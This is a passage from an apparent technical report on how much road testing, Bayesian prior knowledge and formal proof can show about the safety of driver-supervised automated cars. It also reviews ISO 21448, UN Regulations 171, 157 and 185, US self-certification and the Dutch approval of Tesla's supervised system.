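According to the theorem, the least favourable prior has only two possible death rates. It puts all of θ on a single rate no higher than ε, and everything else on a single higher rate. If no one has died, these two rates are ε itself and a rate just above *p*. The assessor's confidence that the true rate is below *p* is then at least

θ(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> / [ θ(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ]

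A prior confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and the target of 95% means 19 to 1, so the test has to improve the odds by a factor of about 2.1. That takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the 275 million that the zero-failure rule requires. With a prior confidence of 10% (θ = 0.1), the odds start at 1 to 9, and the distance rises to 476 million miles. The same formula gives the other rows below.

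| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Death-free miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 70% | 194 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

Prior knowledge therefore reduces the driving required only if the assessor starts out at least about 50% confident that the system meets its safety goal. At 95%, the assessor has already assumed the conclusion, so the claim needs no road test. If the goal were to be twice as safe as human drivers instead of 100 times as safe, an assessor with 90% prior confidence would still need 137 million miles of driving. No amount of driving can support a claim stronger than the goal, because the assessor stated no belief about rates below it.

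The term "95% confidence" also has a different meaning in each method. Under the zero-failure rule, a car as dangerous as a human driver would pass the test at most 5% of the time. The Bayesian figure is the probability that the tested car is safer than a human driver, given what the assessor believed beforehand.

### Forty-three deaths

Conservative Bayesian inference can also require far more driving than other methods. Zhao and colleagues consider a claim that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with at most 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. They suppose that 43 people have died in the test, about the number expected over 5 billion miles at that rate. Supporting the claim then requires about 6.3 and 6.4 billion miles with two common all-purpose priors, compared with 79 billion with the conservative method at θ = 0.9.

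They also list 5 billion miles for the classical method, but that figure comes from Kalra and Paddock's test of whether the fleet beats the human rate of 1.09. To show that the rate is below 0.872 after 43 deaths, a classical test would also need about 6.4 billion miles.

The much larger figure comes from the lowest possible rate, *p<sub>l</sub>*, which looks like the least important input. After a death, the least favourable prior moves its 90% from the goal down to *p<sub>l</sub>*, or one death in 10<sup>15</sup> miles. A car that safe would practically never kill anyone, so each death is overwhelming evidence that the car is not that safe, and the fleet needs about 1.8 billion further miles to offset it. If *p<sub>l</sub>* were 10<sup>−12</sup> instead, the total would fall from 79 to 45 billion miles, but few assessors would have a firm view on which value is right.

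The assessor would accept that the fleet was 20% safer than human drivers only after it had driven 79 billion miles with 43 deaths, which is a twentieth of the human rate. Zhao and colleagues argue that this caution serves the public interest because it keeps optimistic assumptions out of the prior. The result is right for an assessor who holds only the listed beliefs. But a real assessor who had seen 43 deaths would probably also rule out a rate of 10<sup>−15</sup>, and adding that belief would shorten the test.

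A single death greatly increases the number of miles required. In the earlier example, 69 million miles without a death were enough with a prior confidence of 90%. If one person dies, the same claim requires 1.56 billion miles, compared with 435 million for a classical test that allows one death.

### What a proof about a driver model is worth

Zhao and colleagues suggest that formal verification could supply some of the prior confidence. It would apply to a simple safety system that doesn't rely on machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a stop. The assessor would first look at how many of the similar systems that engineers had proved free of faults turned out to be fault-free after years of use.

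Driver models have hardly any such history, and the lane-changing models that Siebinga and colleagues tested performed too poorly to justify starting at 90%.

A proof about a driver model supports the claim only if the model is accurate enough, so the prior confidence is roughly

θ = P(the model is accurate enough) × P(the bound is correct, if it is)

Model checking raises the second factor to almost 1 but doesn't change the first, the probability that the driver model is accurate enough. An assessor who puts that probability at 0.5 has a θ of about 0.5 and would need 273 million miles, so the proof would save almost no driving.

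In their templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) treat doubts like these as "defeaters". The assessor lists the reasons an assumption might be wrong and adjusts the stated confidence to allow for them. They say that calculating this adjustment is a research topic, and in many cases they expect a qualitative judgement instead of a number.

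Some doubts are worse than a low θ, because no amount of clean driving removes them. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a supervised car meets the goal of 1.09 × 10<sup>−10</sup> deaths per mile. The other 10% is split evenly between two ways the driver model could be wrong. In the first, the car is as dangerous as a human driver, and the road test will reveal this in time. In the second, the car is equally dangerous when customers supervise it, but not when test drivers do, because they never stop watching, so the test stays clean however long it lasts.

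| Miles without a death | Confidence that the car is safer than a human driver |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 69 million | 92.4% |
| 275 million | 94.3% |
| 1 billion | 94.2% |
| 10 billion | 86% |

Confidence peaks at about 94.5%, just short of 95%. It then falls because a car that exactly meets the goal would still kill someone about once every 9 billion miles, so a longer record with no deaths fits better with a test that can't detect the danger.

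Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, derive this effect in general. They replace the assumption of independent miles with a two-state Markov chain, in which a failure can make another failure more or less likely in the next mile. If the assessor gives a probability φ to positive correlation between the tests, and the system might be perfect, long clean testing can raise confidence only to about

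θ / (θ + φ)

With θ = 0.9 and φ = 0.05, the ceiling is 94.7%. If φ accounts for the whole remaining 10%, confidence stays at 90% however long the testing goes on. If the system can't be perfect, as with cars, a long enough clean record undermines confidence altogether.

Salako and Zhao find that a few failures can help build confidence, because they show that the tests can produce failures. A long run without failures can then bring confidence close to 100%. This takes far more driving, especially if the failures came one after another. A carmaker would do better to remove the doubt about the tests directly, for instance by testing with ordinary customers.

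### Correlated miles and incomplete records

Miles driven by the same person are correlated. Suppose that one driver in 50 stops watching the road once the automation seems reliable, and that these people would have nearly all the crashes. A team of 20 test drivers has a 67% chance of including none of them. Adding drivers would reduce this chance, but adding miles for the same 20 would not. The same applies to routes and weather.

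Incomplete test records can also mislead assessors. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that either approves an automated car's next action or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. Salako and Muhammad find that if the log records a failure without its type, the assessor's conclusions can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to use the data cautiously.

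An intervention also destroys some of the evidence. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after the car brakes doesn't show that it needed to brake. An analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, and the answer depends on a model. Every takeover in a supervised car raises this problem. A record of 1,000 takeovers is poor evidence about the automation unless someone works out which ones prevented a crash. It also leaves out errors the driver missed that happened to cause no harm.

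### After a software update

All of these calculations assume that the crash rate stays constant, but carmakers update their software during testing and after sale. Zhao and colleagues give one reason a constant rate might still be a fair approximation. If a simple safety system catches most errors, it may keep the overall rate steady while the machine learning behind it changes. In a supervised car, the driver takes the place of that safety system, but drivers also change.

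Zhao and colleagues used 51 months of Waymo's data to forecast how often test drivers would take over, but they recommend such forecasts for planning tests, not for judging safety. Like Koopman and Osyk, they warn that better automation probably makes drivers worse at stepping in, so a fall in takeovers per mile could mean the car makes fewer errors or the driver notices fewer of them.

Changes in driver behavior also distort a test in which most miles come from new owners. Suppose the crash rate doubles after three months as drivers lose attention, and 80% of the test miles come from the first three months. The average rate in the test is then 1.2 times the early rate. Even if the test correctly shows that this average is at most *p*, the long-term rate could be as high as 1.67 × *p*.

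For updates, Zhao and colleagues add another input, φ, here the assessor's confidence that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim in the earlier example.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
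| 80% | about 170 million |

A doubt of only 1% requires 19 million miles. At 80%, the new version needs more than twice the 69 million miles that the old one needed starting from zero. It needs more because the assessor began with 90% confidence that the old version met the goal, but knows the new one only by comparison with the old. The same calculation applies when a carmaker takes an unchanged car to a new city.

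A proof that an update can't make the car more dangerous could help here. Such a proof may be feasible for a braking routine, but for a supervised car it would depend on the driver model, which raises the same doubts.

Carmakers can instead release an update in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues in which a small fleet goes first, and its safe driving supports a conservative prediction for the next stage. This limits the harm if the prior confidence was misplaced. It also puts ordinary customers behind the wheel early, although a short first stage would not reveal any loss of attention that takes months to develop.

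### Validation targets under ISO 21448

ISO 21448 is an international standard for hazards that can arise even when nothing in the car is broken, such as a sensor mistaking a bridge for a stopped vehicle. It requires carmakers to show that the residual risk, the risk that remains after all their safety measures, is acceptable. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain the procedure using an example hazard in which automatic emergency braking stops the car hard for no reason and the car behind runs into it.

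The carmaker first chooses a benchmark. In the standard's example, unnecessary braking must be no more common than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. Dividing the total distance that people drive in a year by the number of those collisions gives the average distance between them, and the carmaker can add a safety factor. The result is the acceptance criterion, *A*, the highest tolerable rate. The carmaker then converts it into a validation target, which is the distance the car must drive without braking unnecessarily even once:

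distance = −ln(α) / *A*

Here 1 − α is the confidence level, so this is the zero-failure rule for whatever level is chosen. The standard doesn't set a minimum confidence level. If people caused one rear-end collision every 2 million miles (an invented figure), the target would be 6 million miles at 95% confidence and 9.2 million at 99%.

Betschinske and colleagues put the confidence in the standard's own example at 67% and say that 99% would take 4.6 times the distance. But a factor of 4.6 implies a starting confidence of 63%. At that confidence, the target distance equals the average distance between collisions, which is 2 million miles here. A system exactly at the tolerable limit would pass such a test 37% of the time.

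If a carmaker extends a road test because it saw an unnecessary intervention, the test no longer provides the planned level of confidence. Suppose it plans a zero-failure test at 95% confidence, and after one failure extends the test to the distance required for a test that permits one failure from the start. A system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit then has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

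### Ways to drive less

Betschinske and colleagues assess ten ways to reduce the required driving. One of the most developed takes into account that unnecessary braking usually harms no one. It causes harm only if another car is close behind, that car's driver fails to avoid a collision, and the collision is severe enough. If these have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5 (again invented), only one unnecessary intervention in 100 causes harm. The acceptable rate of unnecessary braking is then 100 times higher, so the test can be 100 times shorter.

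For partial automation, the middle step would include the chance that the driver fails to correct an error, which a driver model could supply. Suppose the limit is one harmful crash in 10 million miles, and every uncorrected error causes one. To show with 95% confidence that a car meets this limit, the carmaker would have to drive 30 million miles without a crash. If it assumes that drivers correct 99% of errors, it needs only 300,000 miles without an error, but this shorter test can't check the assumption. If drivers actually correct 90%, a car that makes one error every 100,000 miles, the most the assumption allows, will crash once every million miles, which is ten times the limit.

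Another method splits the hazard itself. An emergency-braking system may often predict a collision wrongly but only occasionally brake as a result. Engineers can count the frequent false predictions and separately estimate how often one leads to braking. The second estimate needs data too, and recordings from an older system are valid only if the new system would produce the same kinds of false prediction. The review found these obstacles to some of the other methods:

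| Method | How it would save driving | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant systems | Engineers test each one separately | They may share a cause of failure |
| Sequential testing | The tester can stop as soon as the result is clear | To need less driving than a zero-failure test at 99% confidence, it must reject good systems over 92% of the time |
| Demanding routes | Errors occur more often | No one has shown how to convert the result to ordinary driving |
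| Extreme value analysis | Near misses help predict rare failures | The answer depends on how engineers measure a near miss |
| Replaying recorded drives | New software runs on old data | No validated method exists for new sensors |
| Scenario-based testing | Engineers choose the situations | No one has agreed how many scenarios are enough |

Extreme value analysis looks the most promising of these. In studies that Betschinske and colleagues cite, it predicted collision rates that were consistent with traffic statistics, and it needed much less driving than a zero-failure test would. Replaying old drives has a further weakness for supervised cars, because a recording can't show how the driver would have reacted if the car had behaved differently.

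The review concludes that none of the ten methods is both widely accepted and fully worked out, and that none can completely replace road testing. Lowering the required confidence is easy but, according to the review, hard to justify.

Betschinske and colleagues also list Bayesian statistics, but they are more sceptical of it than Zhao and colleagues. They agree that prior knowledge could shorten a test, but find no standard way to turn expert opinion or experience with earlier cars into a prior. Even a small software change can make that experience unrepresentative. Conservative Bayesian inference partly meets this objection because the assessor no longer has to specify a whole prior. But the assessor still has to choose θ, which largely determines the distance required in a test without failures. Until there is a standard method, Betschinske and colleagues recommend a flat prior, which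 treats all rates as equally likely before the test. This gives the same distance as the zero-failure rule, so under their recommendation a proof about a driver model would not shorten the road test.

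## What approval authorities ask for and where formal claims fit

None of the main rules for selling cars with driver-supervised automation require a proof of safety or a computed crash probability. In Europe, a carmaker needs type approval, which is permission from a public authority to sell a vehicle type. To get it, the carmaker must pass tests, let auditors examine its safety work and agree to report on its cars after sale. In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars.

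| Rule | Automation covered | Before sale | After sale | The human's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | Level 2 | Track and road tests, audit of the safety concept | Prompt reports of serious crashes, yearly data | Must watch the road while the car monitors eyes and hands |
| UN Regulation 157 | Level 3 lane keeping | Tests and an audit, with driver models as a guide | Reports of serious incidents | May look away, but must take over when asked |
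| UN Regulation 185 | Level 3 and above | Safety case, audit and tests | Monitoring and reporting | Depends on the system |
| US federal law | All levels | The carmaker's own certification | Crash reports, investigations, recalls | No federal standard for monitoring the driver |

### Regulation 171 and the supervising driver

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), is the main European rule for partial automation (Level 2). The EU and many other countries apply UNECE's vehicle rules. The regulation has changed since it took effect in September 2024, but the original text shows how the approach works.

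A car must be free of "unreasonable risk", which the regulation defines as more risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable situations. The regulation sets no crash rate or confidence level for demonstrating this. The authority audits the carmaker's documents, tests the car on a track and on public roads, and relies on monitoring after sale to confirm the result.

Formal results can support an application for approval, because carmakers may use simulation and mathematical models for situations that are hard to stage. They must then show that the model is valid for the scenario and that its results match physical tests. For a driver model, this would mean comparing its output with how real drivers behave.

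The regulation also defines "controllability" as a measure of the probability that someone can avoid harm once a hazardous condition occurs. A model checker could compute this probability from a driver model, but the regulation sets no minimum value for it. Carmakers must account for the driver's likely reaction time and explain their design to the authority.

The driver stays responsible throughout, and the car must react if the driver stops watching. Above 10 km/h, these are the latest permitted times for a driver who looks away and never looks back:

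| Time since looking away | What the car does | Distance covered at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Tells the driver to look at the road | 150 metres |
| 8 seconds | Strengthens the warning | 240 metres |
| 13 seconds | Tells the driver to take control | 390 metres |
| 18 seconds | Begins a safe stop | 540 metres |

A driver's glance back at the road can count as renewed attention after only 200 milliseconds, although carmakers must have a way to handle repeated short glances. Brief glances could similarly reset the timer in the Ford involved in the fatal San Antonio crash.

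The introduction to the regulation says that monitoring can't directly detect when a driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else. It also says that drivers are likely to supervise a better system less, but carmakers don't have to measure how much less.

At least once a year, carmakers must report the distance driven with the system active, along with known serious crashes. Authorities can therefore calculate a crash rate, which they can't do from the US reports. But the required data includes only how often the system classified a driver as unresponsive, not how many warnings it gave first. An authority with only this data could wrongly conclude that drivers were becoming more attentive, when they had only learned to respond before the warnings escalated, as the Tesla drivers in the IIHS study did.

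GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists 2026 proposals to tighten the regulation. One would make carmakers describe what the car does if the driver becomes disengaged during a manoeuvre. Another would make them show at least every three years that their safety management still complies.

### The rules for Level 3 and above

Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping at Level 3, holds the car to a human standard by requiring it not to cause reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez et al., 2023) explains that one of the regulation's benchmark drivers helps define which collisions those are. Of these rules, this one comes closest to giving a formal driver model legal weight, although the benchmark doesn't represent the person who has to take over.

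The driver normally has at least 10 seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car starts to stop itself. A safety proof could therefore allow for a driver who never responds, provided that the stop itself is safe.

UNECE's vehicle forum adopted broader rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They consist of a UN regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185, and a global technical regulation, which countries put into effect through their own rule-making. Both apply to systems that do all the driving while they are on, so they exclude Level 2 systems.

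The draft global regulation on automated driving systems required a system to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. UN News (2026) reports that carmakers must have an audited safety management system and show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible. A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

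Under these rules the carmaker chooses how to argue its case, so a formal result could count for more than it would under a fixed list of tests. How much more will depend on the authorities. Their guidance on interpreting the rules was still in draft in 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026).

The rules also require clear guidance for users. FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, cautions in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that even if a car is technically able to drive, an everyday driver may not know how to operate it safely.

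### Self-certification in the United States

US carmakers certify that their cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. NHTSA doesn't approve cars before they go on sale, but it can test them afterwards, investigate defects and order recalls. No federal standard sets out how a Level 2 car must monitor its driver, so a carmaker can sell one without presenting a safety case, a crash probability or a proof.

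The evidence therefore comes mostly after sale, from crash reports and from investigations such as those into Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving. The new global regulation wouldn't change this automatically, because each participating country has to implement it through its own regulatory process, as the law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A US carmaker can still publish a formal result, but no authority has to examine it before customers start driving the car.

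### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Tesla now sells it in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel if they stay attentive and responsible, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026).

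Some newer systems can't meet Regulation 171 as written. *ADAS L2 developments*, a presentation for RDW (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), gives the example of end-to-end systems, in which one large machine learning model turns sensor data directly into steering and braking. Engineers can't always hold such a model to specific limits, and repeating a test may not give the same result. Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law allows exemptions for new technology if test results prove "at least an equivalent level of safety" to the requirement being waived.

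Tesla sought exemptions under this article. Its evidence included more than 13,000 customer ride-alongs and 4,500 track scenarios, according to Electrek (2026). According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the authority also carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own and used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with the system. RDW compared test vehicles with the system to recent Teslas without it. It mentions no proof or driver model.

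This comparison removes differences between makes of car, but 1.8 million kilometres (1.1 million miles) is a short distance for comparing crash rates. Even with no crashes, we could be only about 88% confident that the cars had fewer reported crashes per mile than the US drivers in Kalra and Paddock's figures. The results also may not apply to ordinary owners if trained staff supervised the test vehicles.

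RDW concluded that strict driver monitoring makes the system "at least as safe as other driver assistance systems". This claim is modest because the evidence that partial automation prevents crashes is weak. ETSC, the European Transport Safety Council, asked RDW to publish evidence of a benefit beyond that of automatic emergency braking and lane keeping, which are mandatory in the EU. RDW says it can't always share details because carmakers' information is commercially sensitive.

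Researchers have also criticised the safety statistics that Tesla publishes and gave to RDW, calling them misleading marketing, according to NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026). RDW denies that Tesla gave it misleading data.

After the approval, RDW increased Tesla's reporting from yearly to monthly. In its June explanation, it said nearly 40,000 equipped cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without any "relevant incidents". At the average US rate, cars would be in at least seven injury crashes over that distance. RDW doesn't define "relevant", however. The record would be encouraging if the term covers all injury crashes, but it is harder to interpret if the term covers only those the system caused. The record also covers only about two months, and drivers' attention may decline over a longer period.

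The approved system has changed since then. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW agreed in November to reduce how far the car can exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%. On a road with a 100 km/h limit, this lowers the top speed from 150 to 110 km/h and shortens the braking distance from top speed by almost half. The change should make the car safer, but the earlier data comes from a system with the higher margin.

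Nearly a dozen countries have followed the Dutch approval (Faisal, 2026, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*). EU-wide approval is taking longer. As of early December 2026, the member states had discussed the system at two meetings without voting. France intends to vote in favour (Claims Journal, 2026, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*), but the European Commission wants further safety changes first (Jakobi, *Tesla Assisted Driving*).

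### How a safety case is built

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues start with a broad claim, such as "the system is adequately safe", and use five kinds of step to break it down until evidence can directly support or refute each part.

| Step | What it does | Example for a supervised car |
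|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Safe" becomes "crashes less often than the same car without the system" |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | Motorways and city streets get separate claims |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing | A driver model replaces the driver |
| Calculation or proof | Derives a value or property | A model checker computes a crash probability |
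| Evidence incorporation | Attaches evidence to a claim | The file includes the results of a track test |

Every step in the argument needs a side claim that explains why the step is valid. A formal result enters at the "calculation or proof" step, where the side claim is usually easy to support. The side claim for the substitution step is harder to support, because it says the driver model is equivalent to real drivers in the ways that matter.

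Assessors then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a crash record that shows no improvement. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. For example, the volunteers in a simulator study may all have been students.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case of this kind. Cieslik and colleagues describe it as goal-based and independent of any technology, with a catalogue of good practices. The carmaker can choose its methods but has to justify them. It also needs a plan for collecting safety measurements and using them to improve the car. An assumption about how drivers respond to alerts would therefore need checking both before and after sale.

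UL 4600 doesn't set an acceptable crash rate. Cieslik and colleagues list it among the standards for Level 3 and above, so a carmaker that used its approach for a Level 2 car would have to add claims about the driver's constant supervision.

### A halved crash probability as a safety-case claim

Suppose a carmaker wants to cite Eiras and colleagues' drop from 0.489 to 0.242 as evidence that "the assistance system halves crash probability". The carmaker first has to specify the drivers, the situation and the comparison. A testable version might be: "When customers on a two-lane motorway come within 50 metres of a car going 10 m/s slower, they crash at most half as often with the system as they would in the same car without it."

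The carmaker then substitutes modelled drivers for customers and uses PRISM to compute the two probabilities. To get back from the model to the road, it needs at least these supporting claims:

| Supporting claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| PRISM's answers are correct for the model | Strong, and others can repeat the calculation |
| The driver model is valid | Evidence against it: real drivers who take over brake almost three times as hard as this situation requires |
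| The scenarios are representative | None, because the researchers drew speeds and distances uniformly |
| The car runs the software in the model | None, because no car has the system |
| Drivers comply with suggestions as assumed | None, because Eiras chose the value without measuring drivers |
| The system doesn't cause crashes elsewhere | None |

Only the claim about PRISM has good support. Once it had a product, the carmaker could establish the software claim fairly easily by proving that the code follows the modelled policy and checking which version each car runs. The claims about drivers would take much longer to establish, because drivers have to keep complying after the first few weeks. Doubts about the claims also add up, so an assessor who is 90% confident in each of the six can count on only 40% confidence that they all hold.

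The comparison with "the same car without it" is also a problem because Regulation 171 requires every Level 2 car to have automatic emergency braking, which the driver in Eiras and colleagues' model doesn't have. Suppose that emergency braking alone cuts 100 crashes to 51, in line with the PARTS estimate, and that the assistance system alone would cut them to 49.5. If both prevent mostly the same crashes, adding the assistance system to a car that already has emergency braking lowers the number only from 51 to 49.5. That is a reduction of 3%, even though the system halves crashes for drivers who have no other help.

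The evidence supports a much narrower claim, that the computed policy gives the modelled driver a lower crash probability than no assistance. This is useful to the engineers designing the system, but it isn't a reason to approve a car.

### What formal results are good for

The same model can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another.

| Use | Weight it deserves | What it depends on |
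|---|---|---|
| Proving software components | High | Sensors and brakes perform within stated limits |
| Finding hazardous cases | High | Engineers can reproduce the case in a test |
| Comparing designs | Moderate | The ranking holds for all plausible drivers |
| Setting monitor thresholds | Moderate | The car can measure the quantity |
| Claiming an absolute crash rate | Very low | Every part of the driver model and every scenario frequency is accurate |

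Several requirements in Regulation 171 suit formal proof. For example, the car must not start a manoeuvre while it is warning a disengaged driver, and the system must not become active unless the driver's seat belt is fastened. A model checker can check such requirements against every sequence of events that the software allows, which is more than a tester could try.

Proofs could also cover combinations of faults. Under the regulation, the authority must check how the car responds when at least one unit fails, but it doesn't check simultaneous failures. If a system has ten units that can each work or fail, a model checker can examine all 1,024 combinations, only ten of which involve a single failure.

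Engineers can use an inaccurate model to find hazardous cases, because they can stage each case on a track and see what happens. If the danger isn't real, they have wasted some testing time. Finding no hazardous cases is much weaker evidence, since the model may leave out whatever would cause one.

The lorry example shows how a model can compare designs. Suppose the car sounds an alert only after the driver has looked away continuously for a certain time. With the example's invented probabilities, an initially attentive driver has these chances of crashing:

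| Delay before the alert | Crash probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40% |
| 1 second | 0.73% |
| 2 seconds | 0.88% |
| 5 seconds | 0.99% |
| No alerts | 1.00% |

An alert at Regulation 171's five-second limit achieves almost nothing here, because by then nearly every distracted driver has already looked up or hit the lorry. Different inputs would change the percentages, but an earlier alert would still be better as long as alerts help and drivers don't start to ignore them. A comparison of designs deserves only moderate weight because that last condition is an assumption about how drivers behave.

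A carmaker could also use the model to set a threshold for monitoring how often drivers look away. With immediate alerts, the crash probability stays below 1% until the probability that an attentive driver looks away in a given second reaches about 0.22, compared with 0.10 originally. Above that, drivers would be safer without the alerts. The carmaker could measure the probability of looking away in customers' cars and investigate if it reached, say, 0.15. Estimating it to within 0.03 takes about 400 independent observations at the original rate, far fewer than it would take to detect a change in crashes. But the threshold depends on the rest of the model being accurate, so staying below it doesn't prove that the alerts are working.

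Engineers can't reproduce an absolute crash rate on a track, and errors in the driver model don't cancel out in the estimate. Only a very large number of miles can confirm the rate.

### The case for relying on proofs, and against it

Burgio, Ferrando and Villani (2024), in *Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving*, argue for greater use of formal methods. Cars contain components from competing suppliers, who may not reveal how their products work. Each supplier could instead state what its component assumes and what it guarantees. Engineers could then prove that the components work together, and use runtime monitors to check that each one behaves as stated. The researchers' test vehicle includes a camera system that monitors the driver.

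This approach covers combinations that a test fleet may never meet, including rare ones. It also makes assumptions explicit. If a carmaker published a driver model with a compliance of 0.1, outside researchers could challenge the number, whereas ETSC has had to ask RDW to release the reasoning behind its approval. (A carmaker could of course keep its model confidential too.)

Burgio and colleagues acknowledge that proofs have serious limits, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components and accurate assumptions are hard to guarantee in practice. They recommend combining proofs with testing.

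Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, are more sceptical about proofs for machine learning. Researchers often prove pointwise robustness, which means that small changes to a particular input don't change the network's answer. The report finds that this doesn't show that the whole system is robust. A network could consistently mistake a lorry for a bridge and still be pointwise robust. Some vision algorithms may be impossible to verify for the properties that matter to safety. The report recommends simpler safety monitors and warns against assuming that failures are independent.

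Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) also object to absolute claims, but for a different reason. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, they consider it intractable to show before deployment, from national collision statistics alone, that an automated car is safer overall than human drivers. They propose judging its driving in specific situations instead. Their proposal concerns cars that drive themselves, so it still leaves out the human supervisor.

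For supervised cars, false precision is another danger. The third digit in a crash probability of 0.489 means nothing when nobody has fitted the model to real drivers, yet it makes the figure look more exact than "about half". An official who sees that figure next to a measured braking distance could easily give the two equal weight.

Proofs are easier to defend for software than for human behavior, so these positions conflict less than they seem to. End-to-end systems don't fit this distinction as neatly, because they have no separate planning and control components to verify. Engineers can still prove that surrounding software enforces a rule, such as a speed cap, although the cap also depends on the car reading the speed limit correctly. The driver is the main protection against the learned model's other mistakes, so approval depends heavily on how well real owners supervise the system.
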